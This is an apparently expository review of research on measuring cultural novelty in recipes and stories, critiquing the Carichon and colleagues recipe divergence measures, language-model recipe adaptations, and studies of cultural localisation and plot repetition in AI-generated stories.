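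Lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, helps explain the negative correlation between the two measures. Suppose a reference pool has 100 equally common words. One 50-word recipe uses ten of them five times each, and another uses fifty of them once each. Neither contains a new word, but with equal weights the repetitive recipe has a Uniqueness of 0.76 and the varied one 0.31. The repetitive recipe also scores higher than the couscous with chicken and jerk did. Carichon and colleagues likewise found in their data that more varied texts are closer to the average, and so have lower Uniqueness, but contain more combinations that are absent from the reference set.

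Length can cause a similar problem, because a short recipe can contain only a few of the pool's words. In all four full models, shorter variations tended to come from more distant countries, after controlling for the other variables. A measure that rises when a recipe is short could therefore correlate with distance even if it reflected nothing about the food.

Length has little to do with cultural novelty, but an unfamiliar ingredient is an obvious example of it, and the researchers cite work on traditional food that treats changes of ingredients as a form of innovation. To test how much their measures add to a simple count of new ingredients, they used mediation analysis, which divides the relationship between two quantities into a part that passes through a third and a direct remainder. For New Surprise and geographical distance, about three-quarters of the relationship passed through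 the share of new ingredients (2,596 km per unit, against 873 km directly). About half did for religious distance, and almost none for distance in values.

These estimates are rough. In an ordinary linear mediation analysis, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. For Uniqueness, geography and lexical diversity, the published direct and indirect effects are 12,613 and 3,971 km, but the simple regression gives a total of 6,572 km. Either the indirect effect has the wrong sign or the analyses are not comparable.

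The full models control for lexical diversity, new ingredients and relative length, but not for the number of reference recipes. This is a serious omission because Newness and New Surprise are known to depend on that number. If countries with few recipes in the collection also tend to be far from the countries that supply most of the variations, small reference sets would produce part of the correlation with distance. Comparing every new recipe with the same number of randomly drawn reference recipes would remove this effect of set size.

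### The case for counting words

Some of these problems come from treating each word as a separate item. "Cilantro" and "coriander" may be the same herb, but they count as different words. Embeddings would put them close together. Numbers also stay in the text, so an oven at 350 degrees Fahrenheit looks different from the same oven at 180 degrees Celsius. Such differences are more likely to reflect where a recipe's writer lives than where the dish comes from.

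Carichon and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings or topic models might measure novelty better, but they use simple counts for two reasons. The first is that counts are easier to interpret. In the couscous example, the counts show that "jerk" contributed 0.125 bits, whereas an embedding distance has no such breakdown. The second is that they want to use the measures to evaluate text from language models, and embeddings usually come from language models. If a model represented Jamaican food poorly, an embedding from a similar model might have the same weakness and conceal it. A correlation with cultural distance might also come from the encoding model's own associations between countries instead of from the recipes.

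The second reason is a good one, especially for comparing generated recipes with human ones. But a list of synonyms, a table for converting units and a filter for phrases like "to taste" would remove some of the noise from raw counts and still leave every step open to inspection.

### Who wrote the "Jamaican" recipe?

The labels are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Carichon and colleagues write that recipe users "explicitly self-identify the country of origin", but a title identifies a style of food, not the person who wrote the recipe. The Jamaican couscous recipe they print has the same wording as *Jamaican Chicken with Couscous* on the American food website Taste of Home. Joni Hilton of Rocklin, California, contributed that recipe, which uses canned pineapple and "Caribbean jerk seasoning". Hilton may have a Jamaican background, but nothing on the page suggests that the recipe came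 from Jamaica or that people there eat it.

The researchers also mention a variation titled "Jamaican Jerk Couscous". Another site, RecipeLion, has a recipe of that name, which may or may not be the same one. Its writer describes trying couscous for the first time at 32, a year earlier, and seasoning it and a pork chop with a product called Rasta Rub.

The Moroccan side has the same weakness. The printed example of a Moroccan couscous begins by telling the cook to sprinkle lamb with "Moroccan spice", a name that a cook in Morocco would have little reason to use. People mention a dish's nationality mainly when they expect readers to need it. GlobalFusion contains 109 recipes for Italian lasagne and 257 for Mexican, surely because most people who write down an ordinary lasagne recipe just call it "lasagna". Selecting recipes by the nationality in the title therefore tends to exclude the cooks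 who take the dish for granted, even though the reference set should represent their knowledge.

Mistakes in the labels could bias the results in either direction. Random mistakes would make the correlations between cooking and cultural distance look weaker than they are. But the mistakes probably aren't random. An American who wants to make couscous Jamaican will add jerk seasoning and pineapple because they are well-known markers of Jamaican food. If writers make dishes from culturally distant countries more conspicuously foreign, textual divergence will rise with distance even if no recipe came from the country in its title. The correlation might then measure how English-speaking home cooks imagine foreign food.

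Carichon and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They give the example of "Indian curry", which they describe as a British dish. They corrected the misattributions they found by hand but accept that others may remain. They also warn that writing about foreign food in English can change how people describe its preparation, and that translating recipes from their original languages can alter the phrasing. Translation would at least bring in cooks from the countries concerned. A smaller check would be to translate couscous recipes from Moroccan websites and see how much the scores changed with the new reference set.

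### Divergence and the judgement of cooks

Nobody in the study rated a recipe for novelty, surprise, value or creativity. This gap affects even the researchers' main concept, cultural novelty, which they treat as the subjective perception of a cultural difference. They connect word frequencies with distances between countries, but no Moroccan cook said whether the Jamaican couscous seemed unfamiliar. A cook might be surprised by one word, such as "pork", in an otherwise ordinary recipe, and not notice a completely different set of verbs for chopping and frying.

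Like the other novelty scores, these five don't measure value, which creativity requires. They also can't distinguish an inspired change from a routine one. In the example, replacing lamb with chicken, as any cook might when lamb is unavailable, counts exactly as much as replacing cumin with jerk.

The 2025 paper is mostly careful on this point, and presents its measures as a way to study cultural distance. Carichon and colleagues go further in their 2026 paper and describe the earlier work as having operationalised cultural creativity. The data don't support that description, because the original study didn't test whether more divergent recipes were more creative. A small panel of cooks from the home country and the adapting country could begin to test this by rating a few hundred recipes separately for unfamiliarity, how well the ingredients go together, and creativity.

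The 2025 study by Carichon and colleagues also covers only one kind of cultural product, which they list as a main limitation, along with thin coverage of Africa, South America and Oceania. They would like to extend the method to literature, news and film synopses, but expect the labels to be harder to assign. If a film had a Moroccan director, French producers and a story set in Jamaica, the researcher would have to decide which country to use as the baseline.

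## Generated recipes compared with human adaptations

In 2026, Carichon and colleagues had eight language models write versions of the GlobalFusion dishes for the same countries as the human versions, and scored the results with their five measures. The generated recipes diverged more from the reference recipes than the human versions did. Human versions tended to diverge more when they came from more distant countries, but the generated ones mostly didn't. The researchers attribute this to the way models handle culture. Some of their evidence supports this explanation, but at least one setting in the experiment could have produced similar results.

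### How the models wrote the recipes

A typical prompt is for a traditional Jamaican version of a dish, with a title, a list of ingredients and instructions, all in English. The model must use only the ingredients it lists. "Traditional" is one of ten keywords. It, "authentic" and "prototypical" are for typical recipes, and the other seven are "novel", "unique", "new", "different", "surprising", "original" and "creative, desirable and useful". Some prompts also define the keyword or describe the model as knowledgeable about the country.

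Carichon and colleagues report 44 recipes for each combination of dish and country. GlobalFusion has about 9,600 combinations, which would make more than 420,000 recipes per model, but no model has more than 197,446 valid ones. The results are therefore based on an average of about 20 recipes per combination at most.

All eight models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. They date from 2023 (Falcon 40B) to 2025 (Gemma 3, Phi-4 and Qwen3), with Orion 14B, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 in between. Falcon and Orion often failed to follow the prompt, and about 44% of the instructions they wrote were shorter than 50 tokens, so the other six provide better evidence. The larger, newer and multilingual models did no better at matching the human pattern, but the largest has only 70 billion parameters, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the much stronger models of 2026.

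### More divergence, but not with distance

The generated recipes scored higher than the human ones on all five measures, except that Falcon's scored lower on some. This held both for home-country recipes, such as Moroccan recipes for Moroccan couscous, and for foreign versions. The difference was largest for Newness.

On most of the other measures, the models' recipes exceeded people's by less for foreign versions. When people adapted a dish for another country, their recipes moved further from the references, while the models' recipes stayed about the same distance away.

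Correlations with cultural distance also differed between the human and generated recipes. New Surprise, which counts new combinations of words, had the strongest correlations among human recipes, at 0.16 to 0.27, but its correlation was negative for all eight models. Difference also correlated negatively, except for the two Gemma models, where the correlation was positive but negligible. Uniqueness still correlated positively, but much more weakly than in the human recipes. The correlation for Divergent Surprise was also weaker, and it was negative for Falcon and Orion.

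Newness in human recipes had almost no relationship with distance, or a slightly negative one. Most models did reproduce this pattern. Carichon and colleagues count that as a success, but it is a small one because the relationship was so weak.

The human pattern is a weak standard. The strongest correlation in the human adaptations accounts for 7.5% of the variation, and a recipe with "Jamaican" in its title may come from a cook in California. A model that departs from this pattern isn't necessarily worse at adapting food. In samples this large, even a tiny negative correlation can be statistically significant, so the absence of a positive correlation matters more than the change of sign.

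### The repetition penalty

The researchers set the temperature to 0, so each model always picked the token with the highest score. They also applied what they call a "penalty threshold" of 1.4 to stop the models repeating themselves. This most likely means the repetition penalty in vLLM, the software that ran the models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, gives the formula:

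z′ = z / θ if z is positive, and z′ = z × θ if z is negative,

where z is the model's score for a token that has already appeared, z′ is the reduced score and θ is the penalty. A θ of 1 changes nothing. The handbook gives 1.1 to 1.3 as the typical range, so 1.4 is high.

Suppose a model writing the instructions for a lamb dish gives "lamb" a score of 20 and "meat" a score of 16. It would normally write "lamb", but that word is already in the ingredient list, so a penalty of 1.4 divides its score by 1.4, to 14.3, and the model writes "meat". With a penalty of 1.2, which *LZ Penalty* (2025) gives as a standard value, the score would be 16.7 and the model would still write "lamb".

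This matters because the five measures use only the instructions, which come after the ingredient list. If a model listed jerk seasoning, the penalty would make it less likely to write "jerk" in the instructions. Among human recipes, new ingredients accounted for much of the relationship between New Surprise and both religious and geographical distance. If the penalty kept such ingredients out of the instructions, it would weaken those relationships, however well the model chose them. It would also push every recipe towards less common words, which would raise its divergence.

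This explanation fits the study's finding that the models often failed to use the ingredients they had listed. In foreign versions, some models properly used fewer than 20% of them. A strong penalty on repeated words would cause this kind of failure, but it doesn't explain why foreign versions were worse than home-country ones.

Some evidence from another task suggests that such penalties have side effects. *VideoSTF* (2026), a test of models that describe videos, found that a penalty of 1.3 reduced repetition and made the vocabulary more varied, but the descriptions matched the videos less well. One model's descriptions also became 48% longer. Measuring the penalty's effect on the recipes would require generating them again without it, which would take little compute with open models.

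### Length and style

The models also wrote recipes of very different lengths. The table lists the models in order of recipe length, from shortest to longest, with their scores for prompts that asked for a "novel" recipe.

| Model | Average length | Newness | Uniqueness | Difference | New Surprise | Divergent Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 61 | 0.042 | 0.402 | 0.484 | 0.499 | 0.348 |
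| Orion | 66 | 0.041 | 0.483 | 0.943 | 0.811 | 0.447 |
| Gemma 2 | 114 | 0.027 | 0.385 | 0.714 | 0.766 | 0.483 |
| Llama 3 | 199 | 0.010 | 0.469 | 0.961 | 0.912 | 0.529 |
| Gemma 3 | 274 | 0.007 | 0.474 | 0.931 | 0.900 | 0.514 |
| Phi-4 | 303 | 0.006 | 0.535 | 0.989 | 0.952 | 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5 | 393 | 0.006 | 0.535 | 0.995 | 0.966 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3 | 425 | 0.008 | 0.541 | 0.997 | 0.972 | 0.549 |

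Across the eight models, New Surprise rises with recipe length, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Newness mostly falls as recipes get longer, probably because it divides by the number of words in the recipe. Ranking these models by either measure would therefore largely rank them by length. In human recipes, Divergent Surprise also correlates more strongly with the number of words (0.56) than with any of the cultural distances (at most 0.15).

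Length can't explain all of the excess, though. Longer human recipes tend to have lower Uniqueness (a correlation of −0.52), yet the models with the longest recipes have the highest Uniqueness. Greater length should also have lowered the models' Newness, but they exceeded people most on that measure.

A general difference in style is a more likely explanation for much of it. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compares 120 generated texts with 240 human ones. The generated texts averaged 466 words, 249 of them different, and the human texts 273 words, 131 of them different. Longer texts usually repeat a larger share of their words, so the models' vocabulary was unusually varied. Style also changes between model generations. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), a study of news writing, sentences from 2023 models averaged 18 to 20 tokens and those from 2025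 models about 22 to 29.

The excess in home-country recipes also suggests a difference in style. A model writing a Moroccan recipe for couscous has nothing to adapt, but its wording can still be unlike anything on a recipe website. Researchers could remove this effect by comparing a model's Jamaican couscous recipe with its Moroccan one. Carichon and colleagues list their reliance on human references as a limitation.

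If style added the same amount to every score, it would not change how the scores vary with distance, unless it pushed them close to the maximum. This seems to have happened with Difference. Six of the eight models score above 0.9 out of 1, so even a very unusual adaptation could hardly score higher. Uniqueness scores were much further from the maximum, but their relationship with distance was still far weaker than among human recipes. This objection therefore doesn't overturn the finding that models don't follow the human pattern, although the repetition penalty could still be part of the cause.

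### Asking for novelty or tradition

A request for a surprising couscous should produce a less typical recipe than a request for a traditional one. Carichon and colleagues tested this on home-country recipes and found that the differences were small or inconsistent across models.

Changing the creative keyword usually made little difference either. Llama 3's Uniqueness, for example, stayed between 0.457 and 0.474. One of the larger effects was on Gemma 2's Difference score, which was 0.66 for "original" and 0.82 for "surprising". The "original" recipes may have stayed closer to the references because the word can also mean the traditional version of a dish. However, "novel" has no such double meaning, and it gave Gemma 2 its second-lowest Difference score.

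"Novel" and "original" also produced the highest Newness scores in every model. The researchers suggest that models treat novelty as adding unusual words, and that this displaces subtler signs of culture. The scores are consistent with the first claim, but the second is a hypothesis because the study doesn't test whether the added words replaced anything cultural.

Some scores were already too close to the maximum for a keyword to raise them, but this can't explain why Uniqueness hardly moved. Word counts can also miss a surprising change, such as replacing lamb with octopus in an otherwise ordinary couscous.

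### Wrong countries

The researchers also checked which countries the recipe titles named. Between 25% and 50% of the attributions were wrong when the prompt gave a dish but no country, and 15% to 40% were wrong when it named a country. The most common mistakes were China for Taiwan or Japan, Italy or Mexico for Spain, and Morocco for Tunisia. Most errors stayed within one region and favoured countries with many recipes in GlobalFusion.

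Some of the errors on prompts that don't name a country probably come from the labels. Couscous is as much Tunisian and Algerian as Moroccan, so "Moroccan couscous" is a reasonable title even if the dataset's entry for the dish is Tunisian. GlobalFusion also includes Mexican lasagna as a separate dish, so a model given only the word "lasagna" would presumably be counted wrong for calling its recipe Italian.

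A Chinese title is harder to excuse when the prompt specified a Taiwanese recipe. But the repetition penalty may be partly responsible for this too, because vLLM applies it to words in the prompt as well as the output. "Taiwanese" would lose part of its score before the model had written anything, and "Chinese" could then overtake it. Carichon and colleagues interpret the errors as a sign that models blur the boundaries between cultures. That may be true, and it would explain why the replacement is so often a better-known neighbour, but the model might have written the right name without the penalty.

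### Whether the models lose cultural information

Carichon and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' layers. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each revising the previous layer's output. A technique called the logit lens converts an intermediate layer's output into word probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. The researchers fed human and generated recipes into the models and applied the lens to the initial embedding layer, a middle layer and the last three layers. At each layer, they measured the gap in divergence between foreign versions and home-country recipes.

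For Difference and the two surprise measures, the gap was small in the early and middle layers. It widened towards the end for human recipes but remained much smaller for generated ones. Newness hardly changed between layers, and Uniqueness followed no consistent pattern. The researchers conclude that the model loses cultural differences in its middle layers and only partly recovers them by the end.

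"Lost" is too strong, because each layer works only with what the earlier layers pass on. If the last layers distinguish Jamaican couscous from Moroccan, the middle layers must have contained the information in some form. The logit lens detects only what it can decode as words, and middle layers can represent information in other ways. The smaller gap for generated recipes is also weak evidence, because those recipes already differed less from each other. A better test would be to train a simple classifier to identify a recipe's country from the middle layers, since success would show that they still contain the information.

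Models can also have cultural knowledge without using it. *CulturalMenuBench* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked models to assign dishes to Chinese regional cuisines, with four answers to choose from. None of the eight models in the main test got more than 56% right from photographs. Three models scored between 67% and 70% when given the names of the dishes instead. These included newer models than those in the recipe study, such as Qwen3.6-Plus. Recognising a photograph is a very different task from writing a recipe, but the result shows that a model can fail at a cultural task despite having much of the relevant knowledge.

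### Which ingredients the models kept

Carichon and colleagues also measured the overlap and preservation of ingredients. Overlap is the share of ingredients in the new recipes that also appear in the reference recipes. Preservation is the share of reference ingredients that the new recipes keep. Human versions preserved almost all of the reference ingredients. The models other than Falcon and Orion preserved 67% to 87%, depending on the region, and their overlap was 78% to 97%, generally higher than for the human versions. The models mostly used ingredients that people use in the dish, but a narrower range of them.

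In *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models* (2025), annotators examined 20 recipes generated by the model Mixtral and found that it consistently reused ingredients from online documents.

The preservation figures presumably describe groups of recipes, because an average reference set contains 136 ingredients, far more than a single recipe could keep. The figures therefore don't show whether any particular recipe was faithful to its dish. High preservation isn't a reliable sign of quality either, because Falcon and Orion had the highest figures but wrote the worst recipes.

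The text of the paper names East Asia and South America as the regions with the lowest preservation, but the detailed results show a different order. These are the percentages for three of the models:

| Region | Llama 3 | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean | 85.4 | 84.3 | 83.5 |
| Asia | 82.4 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| Oceania | 81.5 | 79.6 | 83.3 |
| North America | 80.7 | 81.3 | 80.8 |
| Europe | 77.9 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
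| Africa | 77.7 | 79.2 | 78.1 |
| South America | 71.7 | 72.9 | 72.5 |
| Middle East | 69.0 | 70.5 | 68.9 |

The Middle East has the lowest preservation in seven of the eight models, usually followed by South America, and the Caribbean has the highest in seven. Carichon and colleagues suggest that less represented regions, or those with more distinctive ingredients, lose the most. Representation doesn't explain the order well, since Europe does no better than Africa even though Italy, Greece and France are among the best-represented countries in the data.

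The researchers also argue that the models rely on generic ingredients. Their list of the most common ingredients begins with "salt taste", which appears in 30% of the 1.3 million recipes, followed by onion and garlic. They interpret entries such as "optional" as placeholders that replaced more specific ingredients. These entries look more like leftovers from text processing, since "salt taste" is surely "salt, to taste" and the list also includes "purpose flour" and "room temperature". The researchers show no equivalent list for human recipes alongside it, and people also use plenty of onion and garlic.

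*Culinary Crossroads* (Hu, Morales-Garzón and colleagues, 2025) compares generated recipes with human ones in Spanish. Three small open models adapted 500 recipes from seven Latin American countries for cooks in Spain. The adapted recipes relied more on common ingredients than the originals did, and were less varied as a group. The drift towards common ingredients therefore isn't limited to English. But every recipe was adapted for the same country, so the study can't show whether models would follow cultural distance better in other languages. In the study by Carichon and colleagues, even the multilingual models had to write in English.

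Hu and colleagues also found that adaptations closer to the source recipe tended to fit Spanish cooking less well. They measured fit with a classifier trained to tell Spanish recipes from Latin American ones, whose scores agreed reasonably well with the judgments of two native speakers. Dropping ingredients can therefore be part of a good adaptation. This affects how to interpret another result from the 2026 study, which used the ingredients most typical of each country to compare recipes. Human versions remained closest to the dish's home cuisine, while generated ones shifted towards the cuisine named in the prompt, which might be what someone requesting a Jamaican version wants.

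The researchers illustrate the shift with a generated Jamaican couscous that uses mostly Jamaican ingredients and very little from the Moroccan references, alongside human versions they describe as more balanced. The generated recipe is unusual, because their own figures show that models' recipes generally overlapped more with the references than people's did. The human versions aren't always balanced either. The Jamaican chicken couscous in their 2025 paper shares only couscous and oil with the Moroccan recipe printed beside it.

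Even with these doubts, the study shows why a higher novelty score isn't necessarily a better result. The generated recipes scored higher than the human ones, although they covered fewer of each dish's ingredients and some named the wrong country. Suppose someone asks for a traditional Tunisian couscous and gets a recipe with a Moroccan title and instructions that leave out half the listed ingredients. The missing ingredients and odd wording would make it less similar to the Tunisian reference recipes than a competent recipe would be, and the measures would count that difference as novelty.

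## Stories that change the names and keep the plot

A writer can replace the names and cultural details in a story without changing the plot. Suppose Mark buys a sandwich in Chicago after baseball practice, notices he was given too much change and goes back to return it. In another version, Biren buys a samosa in Bangalore after cricket practice and does the same. A program that compares words would find many differences between these stories, although they have the same plot.

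In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) made up this pair to illustrate templated localisation, which inserts cultural markers into a generic narrative. In holistic localisation, culture also shapes the plot, values and themes. Their example of this is a story about a Mumbai driver who is tired and almost home when he finds a passenger's bag and turns back to return it. They wanted to know which kind language models produce.

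### Removing the cultural markers

Researchers asked five models for children's stories in English on 125 topics for children of 193 nationalities. Each model wrote 120,625 stories, five for each combination of topic and nationality. Ninety of the topics, including corruption and recognition, came from research on how values differ between cultures, so the models had plenty of opportunity to vary more than the names.

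The method first scores each word by its association with each nationality. It uses a normalised form of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Carichon and colleagues used for pairs of words in recipes. The usual formula is

NPMI(w, c) = PMI(w, c) / −log p(w, c),

where p(w, c) is how often word w occurs in stories for nationality c, as a share of all words. Suppose "samosa" makes up one word in 10,000, half of its uses are in the Indian stories, and those stories contain 1/193 of the text. The word then occurs there about 97 times as often as chance would predict, and its NPMI is 0.46. A word that is equally common in every nationality's stories scores 0.

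Next, the researchers replaced a growing share of each nationality's vocabulary with blanks, starting with the highest-scoring words, until a classifier could no longer tell which nationality a story was for. On GPT-4o Mini's original stories, the classifier's F1 score was 0.968 out of 1, compared with 0.005 for guessing. It fell to the level of guessing once the top 11% of the vocabulary was removed. For the other models, the share ranged from 9% to 17%. Removing random words reduced the score more slowly.

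These percentages are shares of a list of distinct words, so they don't measure how much of each story was removed. The removed words may also include some that describe the plot. If Indian stories often featured drivers, "passenger" and "traffic" could become markers of India, and removing them would hide a real difference in what happens.

The classifier test is also weak because Bhatt and colleagues trained the classifier on complete stories and then tested it on stories with blanks. Names alone can identify most nationalities, so the classifier could do well in training without learning subtler signs. Its failure shows that the signs it relied on were gone, but a classifier trained on the stories with blanks might have found others.

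### What the remaining text has in common

The last step measures how similar the remaining texts are. One measure is the number of different four-word sequences found in both stories, divided by the number found in either. "Mark bought a sandwich after baseball" and "Biren bought a samosa after cricket" have no such sequences in common, but all three of their sequences match once the names, foods and sports are replaced with identical blanks.

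The table gives the average overlap between stories on the same topic, as a percentage.

| Model | Vocabulary removed | Different nationalities, original | Different nationalities, with blanks | Same nationality, with blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11 | 2.99 | 3.76 | 4.62 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 11 | 1.61 | 2.06 | 2.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 0.93 | 1.25 | 1.41 |
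| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 2.18 | 2.82 | 3.79 |

Overlap between nationalities rose in every model, and by more than when the researchers blanked out the same number of random words. They conclude that the stories share a template. But even with the blanks, stories for different nationalities shared less than 4% of their sequences. Some of the shared wording is what you'd expect in any children's story, such as "there lived a young boy named" followed by a blank, which occurred for all 193 nationalities.

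The last column gives better evidence. With the blanks in place, two stories for different nationalities share 71% to 89% as much wording as two stories for the same nationality. So asking for a Brazilian story instead of a Japanese one changes the remaining wording only somewhat more than asking for another Japanese story does. The gap suggests that some signs of nationality survived, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge.

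This is good evidence that nationality has little effect on most of the wording, but weaker evidence about plots, because two stories can share a plot without sharing any four-word sequence.

The researchers also checked the markers against a list of national stereotypes and report that the matching words were offensive on average for 19 countries, mostly in the Global South. This result may depend on very few words. For GPT-4o Mini, each of the ten highest offensiveness scores is a multiple of one third, as a single word rated by three people would produce.

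### One plot for 236 countries

Checking whether plots repeat requires looking at what happens in the stories. Rettberg and Wigers (2025) combined word counts with close reading in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*. In January 2025 they had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, or 11,800 in total, from prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story".

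In the usual plot, someone lives in or returns to a small town that is losing touch with its traditions, and revives it by organising a community event. In an American story, the event might be the reopening of the railway station. In a Ghanaian one, young people absorbed in their smartphones have forgotten the old dances, so the heroine holds a festival and teaches them. In the Norwegian stories, 20 of which are titled "The Whispering Pines", a forest spirit often warns a young woman that people and nature are out of balance.

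Some of these stories differ in more than names. The American ones have no spirits, for example, and Palestinian characters face soldiers, but the endings are similar. In one Palestinian story, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp, and the villagers respond with murals, vigils and storytelling until a peace agreement lets them go home.

Rettberg and Wigers read the stories for four nationalities closely and sampled many others, so their claim about all 236 is partly an extrapolation. They also ask whether their prompt caused the similarity. The prompt probably contributed, because a request for a "Norwegian story" invites a story about being Norwegian, and heritage is an obvious subject for one. Giving the model a topic unrelated to nationality, as Bhatt and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

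Other researchers have found repeated plots within a single culture. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), a study of Chinese genre fiction, gave several models the same opening and compared the narrative functions in their continuations. A narrative function, a term from Vladimir Propp's 1928 analysis of Russian folk tales, is a step in a plot, such as the hero leaving home. The functions unfolded in the same way in nearly all the continuations.

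### Familiar names and mistaken details

Cultural markers can also be wrong. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) recruited 108 annotators from 71 places to review stories set in India. Each annotator read five stories set in a place they knew. The annotators found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of the 540 stories, and an average of 5.42 per story.

The researchers had developed their categories of error from discussions of stories that GPT-4 wrote. In one of those stories, a guest at a wedding wears an ornament that only the bride and groom would wear. In another, a woman in Kerala goes to a temple and meets its priest, Father Thomas. Other details were accurate but clichéd, such as a South Indian household waking to the smell of filter coffee. One participant said of the stories, "I would say the writer is not from India".

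The 88% figure needs careful interpretation because the seven categories include bad grammar, wrong spelling and failures of logic. Language errors were the most common kind in stories written in Indian languages. In English stories, the most common kind was cultural inaccuracy, at about 0.8 per story. Only one annotator read each story, so we don't know how often another person from the same area would have agreed. There was also no comparison with human-written stories, and a novelist from Delhi writing about a village in Tamil Nadu might make some of the same mistakes.

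Bhagat and colleagues suggest that models fail either by leaving cultural details out or by getting them wrong. Their example of leaving details out is Llama 3.3, which made the fewest errors per story (3.5) but also included the fewest culturally specific items (45.7, compared with 87.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro). However, Llama's stories were much shorter, and both models used 2.1 such items per sentence. Gemma 3, which used 1.1 per sentence, is a better example.

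The researchers also turned the errors into 1,683 questions. The models correctly answered about 77% of the English questions and about 60% of those in Indian languages, and did about as well on questions based on their own mistakes. Multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which make up 43% of the English set, are easier to guess. Still, the models seem to have learned many of the facts they got wrong in the stories.

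### Asking for a tradition by name

The prompts in these studies named a nationality or a place, and a more specific request might produce a more distinctive story. In *Which India Survives Translation?*, Rathore (2026) asked Claude Sonnet and Gemini for stories from three Indian traditions: the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil Sangam poetry and Bengali folk tales. Rathore compared the 54 results with 42 passages from the traditions themselves, all in English translation.

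For both models and all three traditions, the embeddings of the generated texts were closer on average to the right tradition (0.55 to 0.66) than to the other two (0.41 to 0.56). The models therefore didn't write the same Indian story every time. But Rathore points out that names such as Pabuji, which appear in both the prompts and the original passages, may account for some of the match.

He still sees partial homogenisation, because each model's average embeddings for different traditions had similarities of 0.52 to 0.66. That range is hard to interpret without the same figure for the authentic texts. Averaging also removes what is peculiar to each story, so the averages tend to be more alike than the stories.

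Texts generated from Hindi, Tamil or Bengali prompts were less similar to the originals than texts generated from English prompts. For the Rajasthani tradition, similarity fell from 0.73 to 0.47. But the reference passages were in English and the embedding model was trained mostly on English, so the drop may have little to do with the stories.

### Whether people would write the same stories

A children's story about honesty will usually include a temptation to be dishonest, whoever writes it. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of genre may have made the stories more alike. They also asked for stories for children of a given nationality, which needn't be about that nationality. We need stories that people wrote for the same task to find out how much of the similarity comes from the models.

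The table shows what each study compared its generated stories with. *Echoes in AI* (2025) measured how often plot elements recur when a model continues the same story several times. It found that human stories contained more unusual elements.

| Study | Models tested | Human-written comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rettberg and Wigers | GPT-4o mini (January 2025) | Informal: folk tales and television films |
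| *Echoes in AI* | Models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 (published 2025) | Stories and plot summaries |
| Bhatt and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o Mini (June 2025), Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 | None |
| Bhagat and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen3, Aya (published 2025) | None |
| Hamilton and Mimno | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini, OLMo (April 2026) | Word frequencies in novels and Reddit stories |
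| Thennal D K and Hatzel | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and six smaller models (published June 2026) | Stories from the same prompts |
| Rathore | Claude Sonnet and Gemini, versions not given (published August 2026) | 42 traditional passages in translation |

Rettberg and Wigers contrast their Norwegian stories with the folk tales about Askeladden, who leaves home, wins a princess and half a kingdom, and never thinks of going back. Contemporary Norwegian fiction would be a fairer comparison. They also note that human writers can be repetitive too. In a *New York Times* analysis of 424 Hallmark television films, 40% had a heroine who returned to the small town where she grew up.

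The most useful comparison is by Thennal D K and Hatzel, who took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, with two human stories for each, and had ten models write two stories per prompt. To limit copying, they chose human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other. They took one story as a reference and asked which of two others had the more similar narrative. For most judgements, they had GPT-5 extract each story's themes, actions and outcomes, and compared the embeddings.

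When the reference was a human story, another human story was closer to it than a generated one only 30.8% of the time. When the reference was a model's story, that model's other story was the closer candidate about 80% to 90% of the time for most of the larger models. Chance would be 50% in both cases. This comparison is slightly unfair because it sets two people against one model writing twice. But human annotators also saw 28 cases in which the reference was by one model and the candidates were one story by a different model and one by a person. They chose the other model's story 91% of the time.

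People given the same prompt converge less than models do. Showing the models all the earlier generated stories and asking for something as different as possible did little overall to reduce this difference.

These prompts didn't mention nationality, and the stories weren't for children. *I think I can* (Suprawati, Anggoro and Bukatko, 2014) compared 60 published preschool books from Indonesia, Japan and the United States. The Japanese books contained significantly more events in which a character faced a challenge than the Indonesian ones. Human writing for small children can therefore differ between countries in more than names, although the books weren't all on the same topic.

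The assigned topics and young audience probably explain some of the similarity that Bhatt and colleagues found, but I expect stories written by people from 193 countries would vary much more. Nobody has tested this directly. The studies that asked for stories from many countries used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would respond.

### Which measures would detect the repetition

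A novelty score based on wording can be high for a story that changes only the names in an existing one. Suppose a corpus contains the sentence "Every morning little Haruto walked to school with his grandmother". If a model changes only "Haruto" to "Arjun", four of the sentence's six 5-grams change. If those four aren't in the corpus, the new sentence has an n-gram novelty of 0.67.

The table compares how well different measures would detect two kinds of repetition.

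| Measure | Same wording, new names | Same plot, new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen n-grams | Poorly | Poorly |
| Counts of particular words | Only if other words repeat | Only if those words repeat |
| N-grams with markers blanked out | Well | Poorly |
| Embedding of the whole story | Partly | Partly |
| Comparison of plot features | Well | Well |

Hamilton and Mimno could detect repetition by counting words because their prompts didn't mention a country. At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. If the prompts had asked for Indian or Japanese stories, Elias would probably have become Aarav or Haruto, and a list of names would have missed the repetition.

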